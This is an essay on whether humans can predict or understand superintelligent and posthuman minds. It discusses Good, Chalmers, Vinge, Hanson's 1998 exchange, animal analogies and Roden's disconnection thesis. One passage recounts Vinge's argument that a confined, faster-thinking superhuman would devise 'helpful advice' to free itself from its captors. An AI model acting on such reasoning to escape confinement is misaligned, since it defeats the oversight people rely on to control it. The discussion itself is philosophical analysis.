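# Can Humans Predict or Understand a Posthuman Intelligence?

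## What it means to predict a mind greater than ours

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field of thought, from mathematics to strategy to persuasion. Since at least the 1950s, mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers have asked how such a mind might come about and whether people could know anything about it beforehand. All knowledge of intelligent behaviour comes from humans, other animals and the machines humans have built so far. Anyone making a forecast about a greater mind has to assume that some of this knowledge applies to it, and nobody has tested that assumption.

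### Good's intelligence explosion

In 1951, Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", according to a timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). Later writers, though, return to an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can. The better machine could do the same again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Quotations of the passage often omit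 this proviso.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spread this reasoning out into premises, so that a critic can see which one to deny. He writes "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

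1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

Each premise holds only if nothing, such as a war or a decision to halt the research, stops intelligent systems from using their abilities to build others. The last premise rests on induction. If the first AI+ exceeds its maker by some margin, and each machine can build a successor that exceeds it by at least that margin, then enough repetitions will produce a superintelligence.

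The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. This might be false. A 10 per cent gain in one generation might allow only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5, and so on, in which case intelligence would never rise more than 22 per cent above its starting level. Or more intelligent systems might not be much better at design.

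Good was unsure how much anyone could foresee. He expected his own theory of how groups of brain cells work together to explain part of the first machine's behaviour. He wrote of the later machines, which other machines would design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" But in the next sentence he guessed that people would probably build the machine in their own image. Much of the later debate is about which of these remarks to take seriously.

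### Posthumans and the Singularity

A machine is only one kind of candidate. A posthuman is a successor to present humans that is no longer human, and it could be an artificial mind, an uploaded mind or an enhanced person. (Cultural theorists also use the word, for a critique of the idea of a fixed human nature. That is a separate subject.)

Chalmers considers creating artificial minds through machine learning, artificial evolution, or writing the program directly, which he doubts will work. Uploading means moving a person's mind onto a computer. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes two methods: replacing parts of the brain gradually, or scanning the brain and loading the result into a machine. Copying a brain more faithfully does not make it more intelligent, so someone would still have to improve the copy. Enhancement works on living people, through genes, drugs, surgery, implants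 or education. Chalmers suspects it would be at best a first stage, because biological tissue limits how fast a brain can run.

How a posthuman intelligence is created affects how well humans can predict it. An upload starts as a copy of a particular person, with that person's memories and attachments, while a mind produced by training or evolutionary search may start very different from any human mind.

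"The Singularity" is a less precise term. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky separated three theses that go by the name. The first is that technological change feeds on itself and follows curves smooth enough to predict when inventions will arrive. The second is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and that nobody can predict what comes after. The third is Good's intelligence explosion. The mild forms of these theses support one another, but the strong forms conflict, because nobody can consistently plot the technology of 2099 on a curve and also hold that everything after the first superhuman mind is unpredictable. Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who brought the word into use, used it to mean the creation of superhuman intelligence and the change that follows.

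In 2026 some leading figures in the AI industry announced that it had begun, including Sam Altman of OpenAI in July and Jack Clark of Anthropic in October. Altman described one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point. That is a claim about the pace of progress, and it doesn't mean that any machine now exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

### Four questions that people run together

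People who say a superintelligence would be unpredictable could mean several things. They could mean that humans couldn't predict its actions, the particular moves it will make, or that humans couldn't predict the outcomes it will bring about, by whatever moves. They could also mean that humans couldn't understand its reasons, either before or after it acts, or couldn't know what it would be like to be the superintelligence, if it is like anything.

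A person can predict who will win a chess game without being able to predict the moves. A novice watching a master play an ordinary club player can hardly ever say where the master will move next, and if she could do it reliably she would be a master herself. But she can say at once who will win, and she will nearly always be right. Yudkowsky uses a similar case in *Belief in Intelligence*. His own chess was too weak to distinguish Garry Kasparov's moves from those of a lesser grandmaster. His belief that Kasparov was the better player still had content, because it led him to expect Kasparov to win.

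She can predict that the master will win because she knows from the rules of chess what he is trying to do, and from his record that he usually succeeds. Her prediction is also very broad, since an enormous number of final positions count as a win and she could not predict which one the game would end in.

After a chess game, the master explains to a weaker player why he gave up a knight. She may follow the whole explanation, although she could never have produced it, or she may stop understanding it halfway through. She has at least some idea of what it is like to be him, because she knows what it is like to concentrate and to dread having blundered. If a chess program takes his place, she can still predict the winner but not the moves. However, her own experience no longer gives her any idea of what it is like to be the player, and the program may have no experience at all.

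### Reasoning from a known case

People often reason from familiar minds to unfamiliar ones by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the basic form of this argument. A known case (the "source") and an unknown case (the "target") are alike in certain respects. The source has some further feature, so the target has it too, or has something similar.

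Plenty of bad arguments fit that form. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they too had inhabitants. John Stuart Mill apparently rejected the argument, because people knew so little about which properties of a planet might matter to life. Susan Stebbing was more forgiving because Reid had claimed so little.

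Counting similarities will not settle such a dispute, because a similarity can be real and still have no bearing on the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody concludes that congruent line segments do.

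Paul Bartha, another philosopher, instead requires a clear connection in the known case between the shared features and the further feature. There must also be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the unknown case, with no critical difference to prevent it. Galileo's argument for mountains on the moon does well by this standard. He saw points of light in the dark area ahead of the advancing sunlight, knew that on Earth the sun strikes mountain tops first, and had good reason to think that light and shadow work the same way in both places. Reid's argument does worse because he could not say how having a moon or an axis helps to produce life.

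A human analogy can hold for a superintelligence that does not physically resemble a person. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. But a closer match of relations does not always make a stronger argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of arguing that microbes may live on Mars because they live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Present-day Mars matches Antarctica better than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago does, but the ancient planet was more likely to have life because cold hinders life.

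Some analogies succeed even when no causal connection is known. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, and suggested that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He ended with "Let the experiment be made." Nobody can run the corresponding experiment on a superintelligence before one exists. Until then, an analogy can at most show that a possibility deserves attention or give it a modest probability.

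### Running a trend past its evidence

Extrapolation instead extends a regularity beyond the range in which people have observed it. The temperature of a pan of water on a steady flame rises by about the same amount each minute. Someone with readings from 20 to 90 degrees Celsius might expect 130 a few minutes later, but at about 100 the water boils and stops getting hotter. The early readings are equally consistent with a temperature that keeps rising and one that levels off, so choosing between them requires knowing how water behaves.

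People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence. Chalmers warns that such correlations need not hold in artificial systems. Even if people who calculate brilliantly are more likely than average to reason well about other things, a machine that calculates better than everyone need not be wise. Yudkowsky makes a related criticism of people who extend Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The trend reflects what human engineers achieved at human speed, and there is no particular reason to expect it to continue unchanged once AIs do the engineering.

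### "It will treat us as we treat ants"

This sentence, or one like it, often appears in arguments about superintelligence, and it combines an analogy with an extrapolation. Katja Grace (2023) examines a similar claim in *We don't trade with ants*. When someone suggests that advanced AI might trade with people, someone else replies that people don't trade with ants. The reasoning is that ants have nothing humans want, and that if they did, humans could simply take it.

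Grace thinks this is broadly wrong. Ants could do many jobs better than people can, and people would gladly pay them, but nobody can explain the job to an ant or even warn it to get out of the way. An AI could talk to people, which looks like a critical difference in Bartha's terms. Grace grants that at some stage people may be less useful to AI systems than ants would be to people if ants could talk.

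The original sentence needs quite a lot to be true:

- There is such a thing as the way people treat ants. Mostly they ignore them, but they also poison them in kitchens and keep them behind glass to study them.
- The gap in intelligence explains the treatment. Size, the lack of a common language and a lack of fellow feeling are rival explanations. People pamper dogs and eat pigs, and hardly anyone thinks that the difference in cleverness accounts for it.
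- Intelligence lies on one scale, and the step from humans to the superintelligence resembles the step from ants to humans. There might instead be a threshold, such as being able to argue or keep a promise, that humans have passed and ants have not.
- Regard for lesser creatures goes on falling as intelligence rises past the human level. The evidence for this comes from below that level, and most of it from a single species.
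- The superintelligence has something like human motives towards creatures that get in its way, even though ants did not design humans and humans may design it.

Any of these could turn out to be true. If one is false, there is one less reason to expect the worst, but the superintelligence could still be unkind. The same grim conclusion might follow from premises about goals and resources, without comparing humans to ants. Friendlier comparisons need the same scrutiny. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines humanity's "mind children", but evolution gave human children attachments that a machine might lack.

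### Two errors and four positions

Critics often call such comparisons anthropomorphic, meaning that they ascribe human traits to something without adequate grounds. A typical example is the claim that "the machine will resent its makers." Ascribing human memories to an upload of a human brain would not be anthropomorphic, because there would be rather good grounds for it.

Anthropocentrism is treating the human case as the standard by which other minds are judged. Anthropomorphism is ascribing human traits to things that are not human, and a person can do either without the other. Someone who denies that a chess program really plays chess because it does not think as human players do has made human thinking the test, without ascribing any human trait to the program. Chalmers's measure of superintelligence, which starts from the gap in intelligence between a human and a mouse, is also anthropocentric,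 but probably does no harm as a rough unit.

Writers on posthuman minds take roughly four positions, which do not all address the same question. Some, following Vinge, hold that present humans cannot know superhuman minds. The philosopher David Roden holds that humans cannot know in advance, from experience or reason, any constraint on how posthumans might differ, a view called unbounded posthumanism. Yudkowsky and others hold that people can foresee the outcomes a superintelligence will bring about but not its actions. Others hold that a posthuman's goals, economic pressures or its human origins would make it largely predictable.

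## The view that superhuman minds are unknowable

Vernor Vinge first called the arrival of superhuman intelligence a "singularity" in 1982, on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2001, he recalled reasoning that once people had built a machine as intelligent as themselves, new ideas would no longer come from humans, so what followed would be "in some sense unknowable." The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces this recollection in its *Singularity* entry.

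He published the idea in January 1983, in a piece for the magazine *Omni*. Part of his complaint was as a science fiction writer. He no longer saw how anyone could extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. An author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to keep the world intelligible.

### An opaque wall

Vinge (1993) presented the full case for this view at a NASA symposium in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, through computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the brain. The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken of an approaching "singularity" in history, but Vinge thought he meant only ordinary technical progress. Vinge considered superhuman minds the essential part of the singularity,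 and thought that without them people would get a glut of new technology that they never properly absorbed.

Vinge's argument begins with speed. Animals adapt and sometimes invent, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because each trial has to happen in the real world. Humans can run trials in their heads by asking "what if", so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would begin a period as different from the human past as humans are from other animals. Vinge says science-fiction writers noticed this first, because they have to say specifically what technology will do. They "felt an opaque wall across the future", and it was moving closer. Galactic empires had once seemed to them like something only posthumans could build, and now even interplanetary empires did.

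Vinge did not think speed alone would make a superhuman mind unpredictable. He called a human-like mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity", and he was willing to predict what it would do. Suppose you are shut in a house with little access to the outside, and your captors think a million times more slowly than you do. Over years of your own time, you would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. Vinge used this to argue that nobody could safely confine a superhuman machine. He was predicting how a superhuman mind would behave by asking what a person would do.

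Vinge argued that "strong superhumanity" would involve more than faster thinking. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach a single human insight after a thousand years of dog life, though he allowed that it might if someone cleverly rewired it first. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence pictured only the weak kind, which is merely faster, and that thinking about the strong kind would lead to better guesses.

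The dog example makes it plausible that extra time cannot supply every mental ability, so a superhuman could be more than a human who thinks faster. Vinge's argument also requires humans to be to superhumans roughly what dogs are to humans, and the dog example gives no more evidence of that than the ant example did.

Vinge did try to describe the strong kind. Its members would exchange thoughts at widely varying rates, some far faster than speech or writing. They could copy parts of a self and merge them with others, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem. He concluded that the era would be too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", which assumes that minds are separate, unchanging and able to exchange information only slowly.

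These creatures are strange, but the description is in ordinary English that readers can follow. Readers can't easily say, though, how such a being would act or what it would be like to be one. Vinge went on to say that some notions of ethics would still apply. He mentioned a "Meta-Golden Rule" that he remembered from I. J. Good, under which people should treat their inferiors as they would want their superiors to treat them. He also thought that knowledge, memory and thought need never be lost. So his most dramatic essay contains a fair number of claims about what lies beyond the wall.

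Vinge thought a posthuman mind's human origins would not help us much in understanding it. A mind that lived for thousands of years would come to resemble a tape loop unless it kept growing, and growth would leave its first self behind. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview for *Wired*, Kelly (1995) recorded Vinge comparing a person to a thimble of indigo dye. A little of the blue is still visible when somebody tips the dye into a bathtub, and then the bathwater into a swimming pool, but towards the end of time it would be like pouring the thimble into the Atlantic. If he was right, an upload or an enhanced person might be predictable at first and much less so later.

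### Goldfish, flatworms and Mark Twain

Vinge's best-known comparison, of humans to goldfish, comes from interviews and does not appear in his 1993 essay. In a 2008 interview, published after his death in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) wrote that events after the Singularity would be as unimaginable to humans "as opera is to a flatworm".

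He liked to contrast the goldfish, to which nobody could explain the modern world, with Mark Twain. If a time machine brought Twain into the twenty-first century, people could explain it to him, and within a day or two he would have caught up and would probably be enjoying himself.

This pairing is more exact than the word "unknowable". Earlier inventions also had consequences that nobody foresaw, but people could understand them once they came. Vinge claimed that after the Singularity, humans could neither predict events nor explain them afterward. This is a much stronger claim than saying that the chess novice struggles to predict the master's moves.

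He put this most strongly in the *Wired* interview, where he told Kelly that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point." Taken literally, that covers actions, outcomes, reasons and experience. Critics quoted it against him for years.

### The black hole

In the *Omni* piece, Vinge compared the transition to "the knotted space-time at the center" of a black hole. His 1993 essay mentions neither black holes nor horizons. Writers nevertheless often credit him with the image of an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from within which nothing can escape. As an essay from the Long Now Foundation explains, the singularity is the anomaly in the middle, and the event horizon encloses the region where light disappears. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* confuses the two, saying that Vinge spoke of "the singularity at the edge of a black hole".

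Later commentators called Vinge's view the "event horizon thesis." *Event Horizon Thesis* (steven0461, 2012), a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, attributes the idea to Vinge by way of Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of singularity schools. Vinge accepted the term when others used it. When Orban raised it with him in 2008, he replied that he was probably more strongly on the side of the event horizon than most people.

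The images of an event horizon and a singularity support different claims. An event horizon hides what lies behind it from everyone outside, however good their theories are. At a singularity, the theory itself breaks down. Vinge explained in 1998 that by "singularity" he had meant a place where a simple, smooth model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) repeated that nothing had to become infinite. On this reading, the obstacle lies in present models, and better ones could conceivably overcome it.

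Where the horizon lies also depends on the observer. Hans Moravec, who met Vinge at the 1982 conference, agreed with everything Vinge said except the word "singularity", because someone taking part in the change would find it smooth. Moravec intended to "ride that curve". Vinge conceded to Orban that his claim might be "a moot point" if people became smarter along the way. But the claim still matters to people now, because they have to decide whether and how to build such minds before their own intelligence has been enhanced.

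### The 1998 exchange

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity ranged so widely that they rarely examined any one point properly. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. The invitees who sent no commentary included Good, Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Then, from 6 to 20 September 1998, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

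Vinge found the responses odd because this group mostly doubted that superhumans would be unknowable, whereas people in his earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could make a machine equal to a human.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom began by separating three ideas that were all called "the singularity". "Verticality" is technological progress becoming extremely fast, "Superintelligence" is the creation of superhuman minds, and "Unpredictability" is the impossibility of knowing what comes afterwards. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but any of them could be true without the others. Bostrom thought the first two might well be true but was not at all sure about the third, and he regretted that some people had made it part of the definition of the singularity.

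He pointed out that unpredictability is a very strong claim, because it means that knowledge of the world after the Singularity is impossible, not just that people lack it now. Anyone who really believed this would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because a person can prefer one way of bringing it about only if they expect it to lead to a better outcome.

This does not prove Unpredictability false, since a true claim can leave people with nothing useful to do. But it is a problem for anyone who, like Vinge, accepts the claim and also wants to steer the outcome. In 1993 he wrote that humans have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", as the people who start an avalanche do, although he admitted that the right nudge might be hard to identify. In 2007 he told an audience that long-term thinking was impractical in a Singularity future, almost by definition, but in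 2008 he said that human choices would clearly affect the outcome, especially if the transition took years. The 1993 and 2008 statements require at least a slight ability to predict outcomes. A slight ability is enough because even a small difference in the odds is a reason to favour one course over another.

The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics would constrain any machine, and also that prediction does not require certainty. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people could give it a very high probability. A future is predictable to some degree whenever there is reason to think some possibilities more likely than others. A world full of superhuman minds would be completely unpredictable only if there were no reason to think any possibility more likely than another, which is hard to believe.

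Bostrom accepted that what posthumans experience could be as incomprehensible to humans as human experience is to goldfish, even if much of posthuman behaviour were foreseeable. Someone might correctly predict, for example, that a superintelligence would fill the universe with intense pleasure and still have no idea what that pleasure felt like.

### Whether the claim ends inquiry

In his commentary, the novelist Damien Broderick described three kinds of singularity that Anders Sandberg, another writer on the human future, had distinguished. In the "Transcension", humans become something completely different and unknowable. At the "Inflexion Point", progress stops accelerating and begins to slow. The "Wall", or "Prediction Horizon", is a date after which events are too weird for people to predict or understand much.

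Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous of these ideas. He complained that too many discussions ended with the claim that nobody could predict anything about the world after the Singularity, which stopped inquiry just as believers do when they invoke the will of God. Hanson extended the complaint to Vinge's own word, "unknowable", which he said had kept a great many smart people from thinking past a certain point. Some of Vinge's admirers even scolded others for trying, and Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke those admirers.

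This objection concerns the claim's effect on people, and a claim can have bad effects and still be correct. But the objection also has some bearing on whether the claim is true. Physicists learned that signals cannot travel faster than light by working through a theory, and forecasters could only learn where a prediction horizon lies by making forecasts and seeing which ones fail. Someone who declares the whole subject unknowable in advance won't make the attempts needed to find that limit.

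Vinge told Broderick that the prediction horizon was part of what he had meant all along. He replied to Hanson that he liked speculating about superhumans regardless of his intuitions. He added that such speculation would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition was slow.

### What insects know about people

The email discussion produced the most careful examination of the animal comparisons. In one of the selected posts (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney discusses the saying that a posthuman will be to a human as a human is to an insect. The saying implies that humans will understand nothing about posthumans because insects understand nothing about human society.

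Finney first observes that insects probably don't understand anything and may be something like natural robots. If so, we learn very little from their failure to understand humans, because they understand flowers no better. The comparison only works if it concerns something insects actually do. They carry a model of the world, built in by evolution, which guides a butterfly to flowers and away from predators.

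So the proper test is whether that model works on humans at the same level of detail as it does on everything else. Finney thinks it does so reasonably well. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and since some people do try to catch butterflies, the model succeeds in that case. Lice, fleas, ants and roaches have lived closely with humans for a very long time, often to people's detriment. By the same reasoning, people might draw some simple and correct conclusions about posthumans without coming close to the full power of their thoughts.

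This is a good answer to the claim that nothing at all is predictable, but it offers limited comfort. Insects adapted to large animals over a huge number of encounters, many of them fatal to the insect, and humans would meet the first superintelligence without any such history. An insect's model also leaves out some things that matter to it. A butterfly can dodge a hand, but its model does not include a man's plan to spray the field next week. Humans might likewise be able to predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour but not the parts on which their survival depended.

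Two other participants objected to the comparison by pointing to human abilities. Hanson argued that goldfish don't understand people because goldfish cannot think abstractly at all, whereas humans can. Damien Sullivan argued that companies already make things that no single person fully understands.

### The claim Vinge defended

Vinge partly retreated in his reply. He restated his position, saying that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past." He called this the mild form of his claim and still thought it very credible.

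He kept the strong form of the view, that superhumans would be entirely beyond human understanding, but admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He had some considerations that supported an intuition, and several of them depended on guesses about what superhumans would be like, particularly that they would resemble large distributed computer systems. Over the previous five or ten years, he had also found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible.

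He described a kind of superhuman that people might find easier to understand. Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, and people depend on it for a great deal, including much of their creativity. A superhuman's self-aware part might be no deeper than a person's, but it would be supported by a far larger collection of lesser processes that sorted and combined vast amounts of information. Such a being would be "a lot like a human", with extraordinarily good intuition.

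Such a creature would be easier to talk to than the merging selves imagined in 1993, though it might not be much easier to understand. A chess master who says that a move simply looked right can often find some of the reasons afterwards. A superhuman whose best ideas came from unconscious processes might have even less access to its own reasons, and then it could not explain them to anyone else. Its conscious wishes could be familiar even if people could not learn why it made its decisions.

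Vinge enclosed with his replies a short essay from 1996 that offered another picture. People fear the posthuman era, he wrote, because they think of how humans treat animals. He preferred to think of bacteria or companies. Bacteria swap genes across very different types, so even the losers in a competition contribute to later solutions. Companies merge and break up without losing much knowledge. Posthuman minds might likewise combine for a hard problem and then divide into "smaller souls". He introduced this as one "possible flavor of unknowability", adding a "[sic]" and a smiley to acknowledge the difficulty of describing the unknowable.

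On 16 September Vinge restated his two points to the email list, adding that they left the form of the posthuman world entirely open. Hanson gave up the same day ("O.K. Uncle"). As far as Hanson could now tell, Vinge meant only that big changes would come when superhumans arrived.

Complete unknowability is the weakest version of this view. It conflicts with any attempt to steer, it fails even for insects, and Vinge made too many predictions to have believed it literally. The strong claim about understanding is more defensible, since nobody in the exchange showed that human concepts must be adequate to every possible mind. But its support is an intuition and an analogy with goldfish, and the analogy assumes the gap that is in dispute.

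The mild claim that superhuman minds would be less understandable holds up, and there is a better argument for it than the comparison with animals. Past inventions, however surprising, came from people with human purposes, so others could ask the inventor what she was doing or imagine themselves in her place. Both methods become less reliable when the inventor is not human. Vinge had thought more or less the same in 1982. This justifies less confidence in forecasts, but Hanson had some reason to be disappointed, because no one can tell from "less understandable" how much less.

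The mild claim is also about understanding, which the chess novice didn't need to predict the winner. Vinge recalled once suggesting, perhaps through a character in a story, that after the Singularity any goal would be attainable if humans could state it and objectively measure success. Nielsen's examples persuaded Vinge that there were exceptions.

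## The view that posthumans may differ from us without limit

The philosopher David Roden starts from Vinge's essay but defends a different claim. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) argues that technical change could turn some descendants of present humans into something no longer human. He calls this claim speculative posthumanism.

This view is weaker than Vinge's claim because it does not require an intelligence explosion. A quite different technology might produce such posthumans. Roden takes the possibility seriously mainly because natural selection has already produced new forms of life, including humans, and nothing about the present seems likely to prevent comparable novelty in future.

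Speculative posthumanism is also neutral about whether the change would be good. Nick Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity that greatly exceeds anything present humans could reach without new technology. Roden finds this too narrow, because a descendant might gain an ability that humans have no concept for and lose one that humans value. He imagines people who share a rich form of thinking that does not use language. They might stop speaking, and then lose the capacity for thoughts that a sentence can express, such as the belief that snow is white. It would be hard to say whether these changes had enhanced them.

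### Toothbrushes and feral machines

Roden distinguishes two senses of "human". Narrow humans are members of the species *Homo sapiens*. The "Wide Human" is the system of people together with their tools, languages, institutions and domestic animals. Anything that depends on that system to keep functioning and contributes to it is a wide human. People are human in both senses, while a toothbrush is only a wide human. *Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden, 2018) gives the example of a pet pig, which is also only a wide human.

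Even a toothbrush can be called human in a broad sense, odd as that sounds, because people and their artefacts depend on each other. A city or a financial market would stop working without people, much as an animal dies without its vital organs. People could not do long division without numerals and methods that others invented. Technology has even changed human bodies. Dairy farming, for example, favoured genes that let adults digest milk.

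A "wide descendant" is anything that comes out of the Wide Human, or out of an earlier wide descendant, by a technically mediated process. The parent may be biological, technological or a mixture. A child with edited genes would qualify, and so would an AI that another AI designed. Roden can then state his disconnection thesis. A wide descendant is posthuman if and only if:

- it has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration, or
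- it is a wide descendant of such a being.

Roden adds that a posthuman must be an agent, since otherwise every ruin and discarded phone would become posthuman once it lost its human function. He likes the word "feral" for posthumans, but a pig that escapes into the woods is not one, because no technical change gave it the ability to live there. The AI systems Roden knew when he wrote did not qualify either, because people had to build and maintain them and other human artefacts supplied their power.

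By this definition, a superintelligence need not be posthuman. A machine far more intelligent than any person would still be a wide human if it contributed to human society and relied on human engineers for electricity and spare parts. A colony of machines of limited intelligence might be posthuman if they mined their own metal and built their own replacements, although Roden thinks that beings with less than human abilities are unlikely to become independent of human society.

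### A definition without a description

If humans had an essence, a set of properties that nothing human can lack, people could describe posthumans by saying which of those properties they lack, as some theologians describe God by saying what he is not. If humans were essentially persons who can reflect and choose, one way to become posthuman would be to lose that capacity, and people could judge in advance that this would be a change for the worse.

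Roden doubts that there is any such essence, because essences play no part in scientific explanations of how living things came about. The biologist Ernst Mayr counted two populations as separate species if their members don't breed with each other, whatever else they have in common. The bioethicist Nicholas Agar proposed using the same test for posthumans. Roden thinks it would fail for machines, which don't breed, and for organisms whose genes come from a laboratory. But he keeps the idea of one population splitting off from another.

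The definition therefore leaves a posthuman's nature entirely open. If you know only that a woman has emigrated, you know very little about what she is like. Similarly, an upload, a synthetic organism and an artificial mind could all be posthuman with hardly anything else in common.

Some critics doubt that posthumans could break cleanly from humans. *The King of Weird Futures* (2015), a review of Roden's main book on the subject, *Posthuman Life* (2014), points out that humans are inseparable from their technology, so posthumans might seem merely to continue the same history. The philosopher Andy Clark had gone further, and thought that anyone who appreciates how readily people absorb tools into their thinking will stop believing in a posthuman future at all. Roden (2010), in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, draws the opposite conclusion. If changeable systems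 of bodies, words and tools made humans what they are, those systems could later make something else. He also accepts that disconnection might be partial or gradual, as the formation of a species often is. This is a fair answer, though it means there may be long periods when nobody can say whether a disconnection has happened.

### What a limit would have to be

Nothing so far makes posthumans strange. To reach unbounded posthumanism, Roden needs a further argument about what all agents must have in common. In *On Reason and Spectral Machines* (2017), Roden sets out the opposing view, "bounded" posthumanism, roughly as follows:

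1. Some constraints on thought and action hold for every agent.
2. An agent aware of being one can work out, by sound reasoning, that those constraints hold universally.
3. Humans are aware of being agents.
4. So humans can work out that the constraints bind every agent.
5. Any posthuman would be an agent.
6. So humans can work out that the constraints would bind any posthuman too.

The philosopher Daryl Wennemann holds a view of this kind. He thinks a true agent is a person, someone who can reflect on himself as a member of a community and answer for what he does. On this view, posthumans might be robots with strange bodies and habits, but they would still be social and would probably talk.

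Roden examines two places where philosophers claim to have found universal constraints on minds, the structure of experience and the social practice of giving reasons. He argues that neither supplies a constraint that every future mind would have to obey, but he doesn't try to prove that no such constraint exists. His argument works by elimination, so it is weaker if he has overlooked a possible source. Mathematical theories of rational choice might be one, and refuting Husserl on experience and Brandom on reason-giving would not refute them.

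### Dark phenomenology

Phenomenology studies experience from the first-person point of view. Edmund Husserl and Maurice Merleau-Ponty hoped to find structures that any experience of a world must have, and the flow of time was a leading candidate. Someone listening to a tune hears each note as following the last and leading to the next. If no one could experience objects without a flow like this, any posthuman that experienced objects would have to experience it too.

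Roden replies that people know surprisingly little about this flow. He calls a feature of experience "dark" if having it gives a person little or no understanding of it. For example, time seems to pass continuously. To check whether it does, you would have to examine your experience at finer and finer grains, but your attention and memory would fail long before you finished. Roden compares this to trying to remember very fine differences in colour. If people cannot establish the structure of their own experience, they cannot justify the claim that every possible mind shares it.

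This argument works better against precise claims than against rough ones. A listener may not know whether her experience is continuous and still know that she heard the notes in order. Perhaps every mind that has experience has at least this sense of order.

But the listener has only reported something about herself. To show that all minds are alike in this respect, she would need a reason why they must be, and being unable to imagine an alternative isn't enough. Roden cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's suggestion that human experience has a centre because a person's senses and limbs all belong to one body. A swarm of many moving processors might have experiences with nobody at the centre. Roden grants that people may be unable to imagine this coherently, just as, in Thomas Nagel's example, they cannot imagine being a bat. Even Kant, who thought human experience must take the form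 of space and time, allowed that another kind of being might know things without either.

### Reason as a social practice

The other source of constraints looks more promising, because people give and criticise reasons in public. Donald Davidson argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) that only creatures with language can have beliefs. He reasoned that to believe something is to hold it true, which requires some grasp of the possibility of being mistaken, and therefore the concept of belief. On his view, a creature can have that concept only if it can attribute true and false beliefs to others, and it can do that only if it shares a language with them. We say a dog knows that its master is home, but Davidson thought we had no real idea how to settle whether it also knows that the president of the bank is home, if he is the same man. If Davidson's argument works, any posthuman with beliefs would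 be able to talk.

Robert Brandom built a much larger theory on similar foundations in *Making It Explicit* (1994). Daniel Dennett had proposed that anything has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it is the way to predict its behaviour. Even a maze-running robot might pass this test. Brandom objects that the robot's beliefs derive from whoever interprets it, which is possible only if interpreters have beliefs of their own.

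On his account, creatures have beliefs of their own when they take part in a "game of giving and asking for reasons". Each player keeps score of what the others have committed themselves to and what they are entitled to say. Someone who claims that a ball is red is also committed to the claim that it is coloured, and the other players can hold her to that. If all thinkers must play this game, humans could probably understand at least some of a posthuman's reasons.

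Roden's objection begins with a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Suppose every sum you have ever done used numbers below 57. Your answers fit the rule for addition, but they also fit the rule for "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. So your past answers don't show which rule you were following. Brandom himself uses this puzzle against the view that following a rule is just behaving regularly. He also rejects the idea that your rule is whatever you are disposed to do, since people can be disposed to make mistakes.

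Brandom argues instead that rules come from creatures treating one another's behaviour as correct or incorrect. They could have begun to do this before they had language. For example, a doorkeeper who lets in people with tickets and turns the rest away makes the ticket an entitlement to enter.

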